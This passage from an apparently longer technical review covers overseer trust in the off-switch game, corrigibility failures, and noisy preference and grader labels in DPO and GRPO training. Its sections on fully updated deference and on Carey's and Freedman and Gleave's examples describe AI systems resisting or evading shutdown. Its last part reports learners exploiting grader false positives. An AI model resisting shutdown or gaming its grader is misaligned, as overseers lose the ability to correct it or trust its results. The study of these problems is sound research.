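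Between these extremes, the learner gains by waiting only if its uncertainty outweighs the person's errors. The next table shows how much it gains by waiting instead of acting when its belief about the action's worth follows a bell curve with a mean of 1. The fallible person follows the exponential choice formula with β = 1.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Gain with a flawless person | Gain with β = 1 |
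|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a system is most valuable when the learner is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants. Making the learner less certain than that, so that it always defers, lowers the system's value. The loss grows when the learner has more actions to choose from.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs and gives the person separate error rates for good and bad actions. In the example, someone who approves every proposal is right 80% of the time, yet deferring to that person is worth 0.4, the same as not asking. If the person's errors were random, deferring at the same accuracy would be worth 0.56. A learner should therefore care mostly about how often the overseer catches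 its bad actions.

Even a flawless overseer may lack information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant with code for deleting files. The overseer knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, but only the assistant knows which version the code suits. Matching code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code does little harm on the new system (−1), but new code crashes the old one (−5). If all four combinations are equally likely, always asking is worth 1 on average, while running old code without asking and asking only about new code is worth 1.75. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the overseer more information can make the assistant defer less often.

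### Disobedient robots

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and can obey or disobey each one. It treats the orders as evidence about the person's reward function and picks the action that its current estimate ranks highest. The *autonomy advantage* is how much more reward it earns on average than a robot that always obeys.

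If the robot's model is correct and it acts on the average of its posterior, its advantage over blind obedience is never negative. The robot can always obey, so it departs from an order only if the evidence, including that order, favours another action. Blind obedience is optimal only if the person never errs. The robot eventually gains a larger advantage with a more erratic person, but this takes longer because erratic orders are also poor evidence of what the person wants.

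Milli and colleagues then simulated robots with the wrong list of features, where a feature is any property of an action that might affect its reward. Robots that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too often, and their advantage could become negative, meaning their owners would have been better off with robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct model, but still eventually reached the full advantage.

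The reason is that these robots never follow an order that no reward function in their model could justify. For example, a car with three speeds might model reward as proportional to speed, with a factor that may be positive or negative. Either the highest or the lowest speed must then be best, so the car always treats an order for the middle speed as a mistake, however often the passenger repeats it. If the designers add the square of the speed as a second feature, the middle speed is best under some reward functions, and the car can treat the order as possibly correct. Missing features thus cause under-trust even if the learner has the right β.

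How the robot estimates the reward function also matters. If it ignores its prior and uses the reward function with the highest likelihood, it obeys the first order whenever any robot of this kind would. A wrong β then changes only the scale of its inferred rewards, not its actions. The Bayesian average has neither property, though it performs best when the model is right.

Milli and colleagues used the first property to build a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to the same action. If the actions often differ, the robot's model is probably missing a feature, and the robot obeys from then on. In their simulations, the test helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others. They conclude that designers should lean towards obedience until models of people improve. They tested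 only random artificial tasks in which one step never affects the next, so their evidence doesn't show much about the size of these effects with real people.

### Choosing an estimate when the errors cost different amounts

How far to lean can be calculated if the cost of a wrong estimate is proportional to its size. Let r be the overseer's real reliability and q the learner's estimate. Overestimating costs k × (q − r), and underestimating costs r − q. Let F(q) be the probability, according to the learner's beliefs, that r is below q. Raising q by a small amount adds k per unit if r is below q and saves 1 per unit if r is above it. The two effects balance when

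k × F(q) = 1 − F(q), so F(q) = 1/(1 + k)

The best estimate of the overseer's reliability is therefore the 1/(1 + k) quantile of the learner's beliefs about it, where k is how many times as harmful overestimating is as underestimating. This is the median when the two errors are equally harmful, the 20th percentile when overestimating is four times as harmful, and the 80th percentile when underestimating is four times as harmful.

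For example, suppose a company expects 10,000 labels and must hire people in advance to correct the wrong ones. Each unneeded correction it pays for costs $1. Each wrong label it lacks the staff to correct costs $4 more than correcting it would have. Overestimating the annotators' reliability leaves the company short of staff, so k = 4. If it considers every reliability from 60% to 90% equally likely, the 20th percentile is 66%, and it should plan for 3,400 errors. Hiring too many or too few people then costs it $1,200 on average, compared with $1,875 if it plans for the midpoint of 75%.

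The rule assumes that k is the same at every level of reliability and that the learner's beliefs about reliability are sound. If those beliefs are too narrow, the 20th percentile is close to the median and gives little protection.

The rule doesn't apply to a single decision in the off-switch game, where an error in the estimate matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. The value of deferring is linear in c, so the learner can decide using only the mean of its beliefs about c. If it gives a 40% chance to c = 0.9 and a 60% chance to c = 0.55, the mean is 0.69 and deferring is worth 0.43, slightly more than acting. If it had used the median, 0.55, it would have acted.

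Irreversible harm can make over-trust the worse mistake. Suppose nobody can undo the bad outcome in the original example, and it is worth −20 instead of −2. The expected value of acting is then −3.2, so a learner that distrusts the person switches itself off and gets 0. Deferring is worth 0.32 if c is 0.9 and −1.12 if c is 0.6. Over-trust therefore loses 3.5 times as much as under-trust, whereas in the original example under-trust lost 3.5 times as much as over-trust. This result depends on the learner knowing about the −20 and being willing to stop. A learner that still believed the harm was −2 would ignore the person and act, and under-trust would lose far more than before.

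Repetition matters because a learner may discover one mistake, over-trust or distrust, sooner than the other. A learner that defers and later sees the outcomes can notice that the person is often wrong, but one that always acts alone never collects the judgements that would show the person to be reliable. If over-trust loses 0.08 a round and is corrected after 20 rounds, the total loss is 1.6, whereas distrust that loses 0.28 a round for 1,000 rounds loses 280. Quick correction of over-trust therefore lowers k. In preference training, however, over-trust may go unnoticed because held-out judgements share the overseer's bias.

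Repeated rounds also give the learner a reason to stay switched on. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a 100-round game in which the robot has one action worth −1 and another worth +1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut down. It correctly infers that the action was bad, but it does better by idling for a round and then proposing the other action than by shutting down. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the person also answer "wait", so that an order to shut down implies that no other action is worth trying.

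A learner should also weigh the benefit of asking against the harm of interrupting someone. In the original example, consulting someone with an accuracy of 0.9 gains 0.28, so the learner should act alone if the interruption loses more than that. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be safe, but it would interrupt people too often to be useful.

### Fully updated deference

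In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the learner's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted that a learner with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this into a general objection, known as the problem of *fully updated deference*, that a learner has no further reason to defer to people once it has learned all it can from them.

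Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI rules out blue paperclips but can't decide between the other two. If it had to choose between them immediately, it would do better to let itself be switched off, because people know what they want and will pursue it. But by its own estimate, it would do better still to refuse, find out which theory is right and then act on it.

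The threshold table shows the same result. When the learner's probability that an action is good rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the accuracy the person needs rises from 67% to 98%. Someone who is right nine times in ten can therefore stop a learner at 0.8 but not one at 0.99. Considering the veto before deciding doesn't change the more confident learner's choice, because the veto lowers the odds that the action is good only from 99:1 to 11:1, and the action still looks worthwhile.

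If the learner's 0.99 is justified, overruling the person does more good than harm. The danger is that the learner becomes certain of something false. A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false still becomes confident in the one closest to the truth, so more data makes it less willing to defer without making it right. In a comment on his post with Freedman, Gleave describes an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. If the person asks for chocolate, the AI may assume they just don't want to admit to plain tastes.

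Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, replied to Astral Codex Ten that the learner would let itself be switched off, for the reasons given in the paper. It starts with a weak prior over what people want and converges only gradually. He also argued that designing a method for learning human values is real progress, because it is much easier than writing those values down. Yudkowsky agreed that this is progress but not that the learner would allow itself to be switched off. He thought that if the method learns the wrong values, the AI's best course is still to extract what information it can and then pursue those values. Even with a perfect method, he thought, the AI would do what people want but wouldn't let them shut it down.

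Another reply is that the objection is about misspecification. If the prior gives the true preferences some probability, and the learner's model of people is right, a fully updated learner refuses to shut down only when shutting down would be a mistake. This is correct, but the objection's main point stands, because people want an off switch mostly in case the prior or the model is wrong, and uncertainty about the reward offers little protection then. It is more useful early on, when the learner still has much to learn and its uncertainty reflects that.

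In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions whether the argument for deference holds even at that stage. An AI might not value learning in the way the argument requires, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

### Obedience that survives a programming error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a simple error can remove a robot's reason to defer. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It then prefers the risky action whatever the person orders. This causes the −50 outcome in 5% of all cases, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can gain in all the other cases together.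 An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because an order to shut down is only more evidence about which value the risky action has, and that no longer affects the robot's choice.

Carey's first remedy is to build the robot to always obey an order to shut down. The person can then achieve an average payoff of 0.9. The remedy fails if the faulty robot can avoid situations where the switch works, because it expects to gain by doing so. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when nothing is wrong. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch would leave it worse off, but not if it would gain even slightly. Carey chose the numbers to make the robot fail, so the example shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common.

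The test that Milli and colleagues proposed can miss errors of this kind too. Carey imagines a robot that can't distinguish two actions, one good and one bad, and always performs the bad one. During the trial period, it sees the person choose what looks like the same action every time, so its predictions seem perfect and it passes the test. It then does harm indefinitely. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every order to shut down.

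Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly uses separate rewards in a fixed order of priority. The system considers its task only after it has satisfied the higher-ranked safety rewards, so no gain on the task can outweigh them. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the system instead learns from rewards when to act and when to ask. It doesn't need to be uncertain about what people want, but its rewards must favour asking in the right situations.

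Hard-wired obedience fixes the learner's trust in one kind of order at the maximum, and how much this can lose depends on how good the learner's own judgement is. In the original example, a learner that always defers loses at most 0.2 compared with acting alone, as long as the person does no worse than a coin flip, while one that never defers can lose 0.4. If the learner is justified in being 99% sure of its actions, the figures become 0.49 for always deferring and 0.02 for never deferring.

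## Correcting preference labels for an assumed error rate

Preference training also usually places nearly full trust in the annotators' labels. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for mistakes between responses of similar quality, but not for annotators who misread the question or click on the wrong button. Developers who expect such mistakes can assume a *flip rate*, ε, the share of labels with the wrong response marked as better, and adjust the training loss for it.

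*ROPO* (2024) cites many studies that found incorrect or ambiguous preferences in 20% to 40% of labels. If part of that figure reflects disagreement between annotators, the flip rate is lower, because two annotators can disagree when either one makes an error.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues published *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) in 2023. It is the best-known method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for fine-tuning with a KL penalty, π(x) ∝ π0(x) × exp(r(x)/λ), and solves it for the reward:

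r(x) = λ log(π(x)/π0(x)) + constant

The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the gap between two rewards. If a label names response w as better than response l, the gap is

m = λ log(π(w)/π0(w)) − λ log(π(l)/π0(l))

The Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 then gives the label a probability of p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and DPO's loss is L(w, l) = −log p. Lowering this loss makes the recorded labels more probable, so the language model serves as its own reward model.

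With many labels for similar pairs, the average loss is lowest when p equals the share of labels that favour w. The value of λ determines how much the model must change to reach that p. To reach p = 0.9, training must multiply the odds of w to l by 9^(1/λ), which is 81 at λ = 0.5.

### Smoothing and debiasing

Suppose that 90% of true preferences favour answer A over answer B, and that random errors flip 20% of the labels. A then receives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the labels. Plain DPO fits this 74% rate, so at λ = 0.5 it multiplies the odds of A by about 8, instead of the 81 that the true preferences would give.

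*Label smoothing* mixes in the reversed label:

(1 − ε) L(w, l) + ε L(l, w)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit this version, also known as conservative DPO, to a 2023 note by Mitchell. It limits memorisation because, for a single label, the smoothed loss is lowest at p = 1 − ε, while the plain loss keeps falling as p approaches 1. But averaged over many labels, smoothing pulls the learned preference towards one half. With ε = 0.2, the smoothed loss is lowest at 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.64. The same calculation turned 0.9 into 0.74, so smoothing in effect applies the annotators' errors a second time.

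Chowdhury and colleagues propose a *debiased loss*, which subtracts the expected effect of the flips:

((1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)) / (1 − 2ε)

To see why it works, suppose the correct label is A over B, and write a for L(A, B) and b for L(B, A). With probability 1 − ε the learner sees the correct label, and the loss is ((1 − ε)a − εb)/(1 − 2ε). With probability ε it sees the reverse, and the loss is ((1 − ε)b − εa)/(1 − 2ε). The expected loss is therefore

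((1 − ε)²a − ε(1 − ε)b + ε(1 − ε)b − ε²a) / (1 − 2ε)

The terms in b cancel, leaving a × ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, this equals a, the loss on the correct label. If ε is right, the debiased learner's target is 0.9.

Flips still make the labels less informative. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of models and a known flip rate ε, that the error is at most of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. To get the same guarantee, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels at ε = 0.2 as with no flips, and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

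### What a wrong flip rate does

If a share q of the observed labels favours A and the assumed error rate is ε, the target probability for A is (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) under smoothing and (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) under debiasing. In the example, q is 0.74 and the true flip rate is 0.2.

| Assumed ε | Smoothing aims at | Debiasing aims at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
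| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.10 (impossible) |

Overestimating the flip rate makes a learner trained with label smoothing underconfident in its preference predictions, but makes one trained with a debiased loss overconfident. With the debiased loss, assuming that annotators are less reliable than they are therefore leads the learner to follow the majority of them too strongly.

Because L(l, w) equals L(w, l) + m, the smoothed loss is L(w, l) + εm and the debiased loss is L(w, l) − εm/(1 − 2ε). Smoothing therefore penalises a large gap between the two responses, while debiasing rewards it. At ε = 0.3, the reward for a larger gap outweighs the loss from the labels that favour B, so the average loss falls without bound as the gap grows.

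The debiased loss has no lower bound whenever ε exceeds the share of labels on the minority side, here 26%. On clear-cut questions, even a slight overestimate of ε can cause this. If everyone truly prefers A and 20% of labels are flipped, B receives 20% of the labels, and any ε above 0.2 removes the lower bound. A pair with only one label has no minority side, so a model flexible enough to memorise each label can lower the loss without limit even when ε is right. In practice, developers rely on limited training to prevent this.

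Yang et al. (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, split the error of any such correction into the bias it would add on clean labels and the effect of the flips it fails to correct. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, show how large that bias can be. When they estimated the weights of a simulated reward function from labels with no flips, the relative error was 0.16 without correction, 0.24 with smoothing and 0.45 with debiasing. For both corrections, they used clean validation labels to choose the best of several values of ε, but all of those values were positive.

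Chowdhury and colleagues treat ε as known in their theory but tune it by cross-validation in practice, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. Choosing ε this way requires held-out labels without flips, or some other measure of quality. If the held-out labels contain the same flips and the developer compares ordinary DPO losses, a model that predicts 0.74 scores best, and apart from any effect on overfitting, that is the model trained with ε = 0.

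Neither loss corrects systematic errors. If the biased overseer wrongly names B 60% of the time, debiasing with ε = 0.2 trains the model toward a preference of 0.67 for B.

### Tests of the two corrections

Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set. They flipped some labels at random and gave both corrections the true flip rate. A reward model then compared the trained models' replies to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. The table gives the win rates.

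| Loss | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Smoothed | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Debiased | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |

The order matches the formulas. Yet with 30% of labels flipped, the smoothed model picked the better response most often in held-out pairs with clean labels (66.9%, against 65.3% for plain DPO and 64.3% for debiasing). An underconfident model would show this pattern, since it can rank the better response higher without raising its probability much.

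Smoothing did better in other experiments. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on data with 30% of labels flipped. The win rate was 56.8% with plain DPO, 60.5% with smoothing and 62.1% with debiasing. But in *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) used the original UltraFeedback labels with no added flips, and neither correction reliably helped. Across three models, smoothing won 47% to 49% of comparisons against plain DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, and debiasing won 47% to 50%. Debiasing thus did well where researchers had added random flips, but made little difference on ordinary labels, whose errors are unknown and may not be random.

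### Flip rates that vary between pairs

A single ε treats every pair as equally error-prone. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own ε and use the exact probability of seeing the label:

loss = −log((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p))

With a correct ε, minimizing this loss also recovers the true preference of 0.9. The loss never falls below zero, so overestimating ε can't send it to minus infinity, though it can still make the learner overconfident. The two losses differ mainly in how hard each label pushes on the gap m, which the table shows for ε = 0.2.

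| Probability the model gives the label | Plain DPO | Smoothed | Debiased | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.21 |

Plain DPO, smoothing and debiasing all give the most weight to the labels that the model contradicts. If the model is reasonably accurate, those labels are also the most likely to be wrong. In the bottom row, the chance that the label is flipped is 0.18/0.26, or 69%, and the exact probability takes this into account.

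Xu and colleagues estimate each pair's flip probability, ε, from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is and the rewards the language model implies for them. They alternate between updating this flip model and updating the language model. To test the method, they built a flip model of the same general form and reversed the label of every pair to which it gave a flip probability of 0.8 or more. The learner could use only the length features.

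They trained a billion-parameter Pythia model on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped in this way. The new method picked the better response in 70.8% of clean test pairs, compared with 51.9% for plain DPO, 53.9% for smoothing and 47.7% for debiasing. Its lead in the quality of generated text was smaller, with 69.8% of comparisons won against the starting model, compared with 67.1% for smoothing. The method's accuracy was no lower with 40% of labels flipped than with 20%, which suggests that the flips were easy to recognise, whereas real errors may be less regular.

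Xu and colleagues prove that the method learns the right preferences if the flip model is right, and the right flip model if the preferences are right, but in practice it has to learn both from the same labels. The flip model's features are also the same whichever response the annotator chose, so it can capture labels being less reliable when two responses differ greatly in length, but not annotators wrongly favouring the longer one.

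### A separate weight for every label

The main method of Luo and colleagues, reliability-weighted DPO, goes further by giving each label its own weight, equal to 1 − ε for that label. A label with a weight of 1 counts as in plain DPO, one with a weight of 0.5 has no effect, and one with a weight of 0 counts in reverse. Freely chosen weights could explain away any label, so the method penalises weights below 1. It works as follows:

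1. Train with plain DPO, with every weight at 1.
2. Calculate the gap m for each label and divide it by a measure of how widely the gaps vary.
3. Keep the weight at 1 if the model agrees with the label or contradicts it only mildly. Otherwise lower the weight, and lower it more for a stronger contradiction.
4. Train again with the new weights and return to step 2.

The penalty stops growing at some point, so certain settings let a weight fall all the way to 0.

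It is hard to tell from a single label whether it was flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that if flipped and correct labels are equally common, even someone who knows the true preferences will misclassify a label with probability 1/(1 + exp(|m|)), where m is the log-odds of the true preference. If 74% of people truly prefer A, this probability is 26%, because a label for B may be a minority opinion. Finding every flip among 20,000 labels would require |m| to be about log 20,000 ≈ 10 on every pair, meaning preferences of roughly 20,000 to 1.

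On the language model, they used settings that kept every weight at or above one half, so the method could discount labels but not reverse them. It won 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of comparisons at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, which was better than plain DPO on unflipped labels. The method of Cho and colleagues, which uses the model's own gap to treat each pair as correct, flipped or tied, did about as well, winning 53.7%, 54.2% and 54.0%.

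Detecting flipped labels probably explains only part of these gains. Reliability weighting lowered the weight of only about 30% of the flipped labels, and at least half of the labels it discounted were correct. Cho and colleagues' method made corrections that fell on flipped labels no more often than chance, yet its win rates were the same. Both methods also beat plain DPO when nobody had flipped any labels. They may help mainly by reducing the influence of pairs that are hard for the model, whether or not the labels are wrong.

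The figures above are for two passes through the data. After only one pass, the win rate of reliability weighting still fell from 46.2% at 10% flips to 31.6% at 30%. Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation based on uniformly random flips. Their analysis guarantees that discounting suspect labels helps only once the model gives the wrong order an average probability below ε. That probability starts at one half, so early discounting removes more correct guidance than error. This is a reason to train on the labels at face value first, as all these methods do in some form.

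### Random and feature-dependent flips

Luo and colleagues flipped the language model's labels only at random. To study systematic errors, they returned to simulated reward functions, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. They flipped labels at random in one set of simulations, while in another they used features with a skewed distribution and concentrated the flips on pairs with high values of a feature unrelated to the true preference. The angle between the estimated and true weights measures how accurately the learner weighs the features relative to one another, regardless of scale. The table gives averages over flip rates from 10% to 40%.

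| Method | Relative error, random | Angle, random | Relative error, feature-dependent | Angle, feature-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.63 | 22° | 0.67 | 34° |
| Debiased | 0.41 | 22° | 0.56 | 34° |
| Reliability-weighted | 0.38 | 22° | 0.53 | 32° |
| Fit to the correct labels | 0.16 | 9° | 0.17 | 9° |

Random flips mostly shrank the estimated weights, and the corrections restored much of their size without improving their direction. Feature-dependent flips also pulled the estimate in a wrong direction. Reliability weighting removed only about 6% of the extra angular error, and at a 40% flip rate every method was off by about 58°. Even these results depended on clean data, because the researchers tuned every method on the fifth of comparisons that kept their correct labels in each simulation.

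Luo and colleagues also describe a case in which their method can't detect the wrong labels. Suppose annotators always choose the more confident response, which is also the more accurate one in 70% of pairs but the less accurate one in the other 30%. A preference for confidence then fits every label. Plain DPO learns that preference in step 1, so in step 3 the model's preferences match all the labels and every weight stays at 1.

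## Training against a grader: random errors and errors the learner can exploit

A wrong label in a fixed preference data set may mislead the learner, but the learner can't cause more labels like it. In reinforcement learning, the learner writes the responses that the grader judges, so its behaviour affects how often the grader errs. If a grader wrongly accepts one kind of bad response and training makes that kind more common, the error rate rises even though the grader hasn't changed.

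The grader is often a program that compares an answer with a key or runs code against tests, and sometimes another language model. A *false positive* is a wrong response that it accepts, and a *false negative* is a right response that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses accepted, and the false-negative rate is the share of right responses rejected. Together they give

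J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often than right ones. If the grader has the same accuracy c on right and wrong responses, J is 2c − 1, so an accuracy of 90% gives a J of 0.8.

### How J scales the learning signal

In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the learner writes several responses to the same problem, and the grader gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The *advantage* of a response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

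If the grader's errors are random, a right response gets an average reward of 1 − (false-negative rate), and a wrong one gets the false-positive rate. The difference is J. For example, if the false-positive rate is 20%, the false-negative rate is 10% and the learner is right 40% of the time, right responses average 0.9, wrong ones average 0.2, and the overall average is 0.48. Before division by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0.42 and −0.28. With a perfect grader they would be 0.6 and −0.4, so the errors multiply both by J = 0.7.

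Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this to work out how the share of wrong responses, p, changes during training:

1. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, gives an average gap of J/σ between the advantages of right and wrong responses.
2. Each training step lowers the log odds of a wrong response in proportion to p(1 − p) × J/σ. The factor p(1 − p) is there because the learner needs both right and wrong responses to compare.
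3. A small change in the log odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

With s as the step size, the result is

change in p per step = −s × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Only J can change the sign. If J is positive, wrong responses gradually disappear. If J is zero, accuracy drifts at random. If J is negative, wrong responses replace correct ones.

Rad and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems, adding random errors to the unit test results. They ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems.

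| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. The theory also implies that with any positive J, the learner eventually reaches the same accuracy as it would with a perfect grader, so noise only slows learning. The experiment doesn't confirm this, because the noisy runs were still behind when training ended after 1,410 steps.

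The delay can also be much longer than J suggests. With a perfect grader, σ shrinks as wrong responses become rare, which keeps training fast. If the grader keeps rejecting right responses, σ stays large, which slows training. At a false-negative rate of 50% and no false positives, the formula gives 58% of the speed with a perfect grader when half the responses are wrong, but only 10% when 1 in 100 is wrong.

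False positives did more damage than false negatives at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues connect this with how fast errors vanish late in training, but their own formula predicts faster learning with false positives at that stage. Early training explains the result better. When most responses are wrong and the grader rejects all the wrong ones, rewards are rare, σ is small, and each reward has a large effect on the learner. For a problem that the learner solves 12.8% of the time, J/σ is 2.3 times as large with only false negatives as with only false positives, assuming large groups. For groups of eight, as in the experiment, the ratio is only about 1.25, because with only false negatives nearly three quarters of the groups contain no reward and the learner learns nothing from them.

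Random errors do change the final result when training includes a KL penalty, which Rad and colleagues did not use. Under the fine-tuning formula, training multiplies the odds of a right response by exp(J/λ). Suppose the learner starts out right 20% of the time and λ is 0.2. It ends up right 97% of the time with a perfect grader, but only 65% of the time at J = 0.4, however long training lasts. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove the same for GRPO. They estimated the error rates of reward models and used them to correct the advantages, much as the debiased loss corrects preference labels. This raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding.

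### How much random error a learner tolerates

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of graders' errors and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, for example, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards for a random 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. When they reversed the rewards for 50% of the questions, which makes J zero, training failed.

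Other models tolerate fewer reward errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of rewards were reversed. J was still 0.4, and the theory predicts only slower learning at that level.

The Qwen result may also be weak evidence about learning from a noisy grader, because the model improved almost as much when its answers weren't checked at all. Lv and colleagues rewarded it only for phrases typical of careful reasoning, and its accuracy peaked at 70.2% before declining as its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. Gupta and Joshi describe similar findings for the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. That model may have seen the test, since it could complete more than half of the problems when given only the first 60% of each. Of the 46 studies in the survey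 that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the evidence that random errors are mostly harmless is narrower than the number of studies suggests.

How the errors are grouped matters too. Reversing the rewards for a whole group of responses reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is exactly (1 − 2f) times its error-free value. Errors on single responses are more disruptive. If all eight responses in a group are right, a perfect grader gives them equal rewards, and the group has no effect on the learner. But if the grader rejects one of them by mistake, that response gets an advantage of −2.6, and training pushes the learner away from a right answer.

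Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared grading errors on whole groups of responses with errors on single responses, using simple Python problems. Their Qwen model scored 0.890 with a perfect grader and lost less than a percentage point when they reversed the grades of up to 20% of groups, though the uncertainty range at 20% allows a loss of almost 3 points. When they reversed the grades of 10% of single responses, the model's best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for 10% of groups. This contradicts Lv and colleagues, who considered errors on single responses nearly harmless, but the result rests on only two runs.

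Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted the test results. Training against a judge with 30 billion parameters gave a best score of 0.871, but training against one with 4 billion gave only 0.704. A judge of this kind doesn't err at random, so we can't predict its effect on a learner from its error rate alone.

### Errors the learner can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, isolated the effect of systematic errors. They built specific errors into the grader and trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task a program can grade perfectly. Before training, the two models in the table answered about 21% and 16% of problems correctly when sampled the same way as in training.

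| Errors built into the grader | Qwen3-1.7B afterwards | OLMo3-7B afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
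| Accepts any response with a word tied to an unreliable method | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the learner could avoid them. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every answer in English. At the start it rejected nearly all correct answers, so J was close to zero and the theory for random errors would predict almost no learning. But Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving. A learner can't always avoid such errors. If the grader rejects every answer in some subject, the learner gets no useful signal there.

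Systematic false positives did far more damage. The learner adopted the polite word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but once almost every response earned the reward, it had nothing left to learn from and its accuracy levelled off. The other word came with a bad method, so rewarding the word also rewarded the method, and the learner lost the ability to do the task.

To find out what separates these outcomes, Egashira and colleagues trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The starting model used each phrase in 5% to 15% of its responses. Phrases that tended to accompany right answers led to a plateau. Phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers led to collapse if they were common at the start, but usually faded if they were rarer. For two phrases with nearly the same association with wrong answers, the model's final accuracy was 2% with the one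 initially used in 12.8% of responses and 89% with the one initially used in 5.9%.

### Low error rates and uniform discounts

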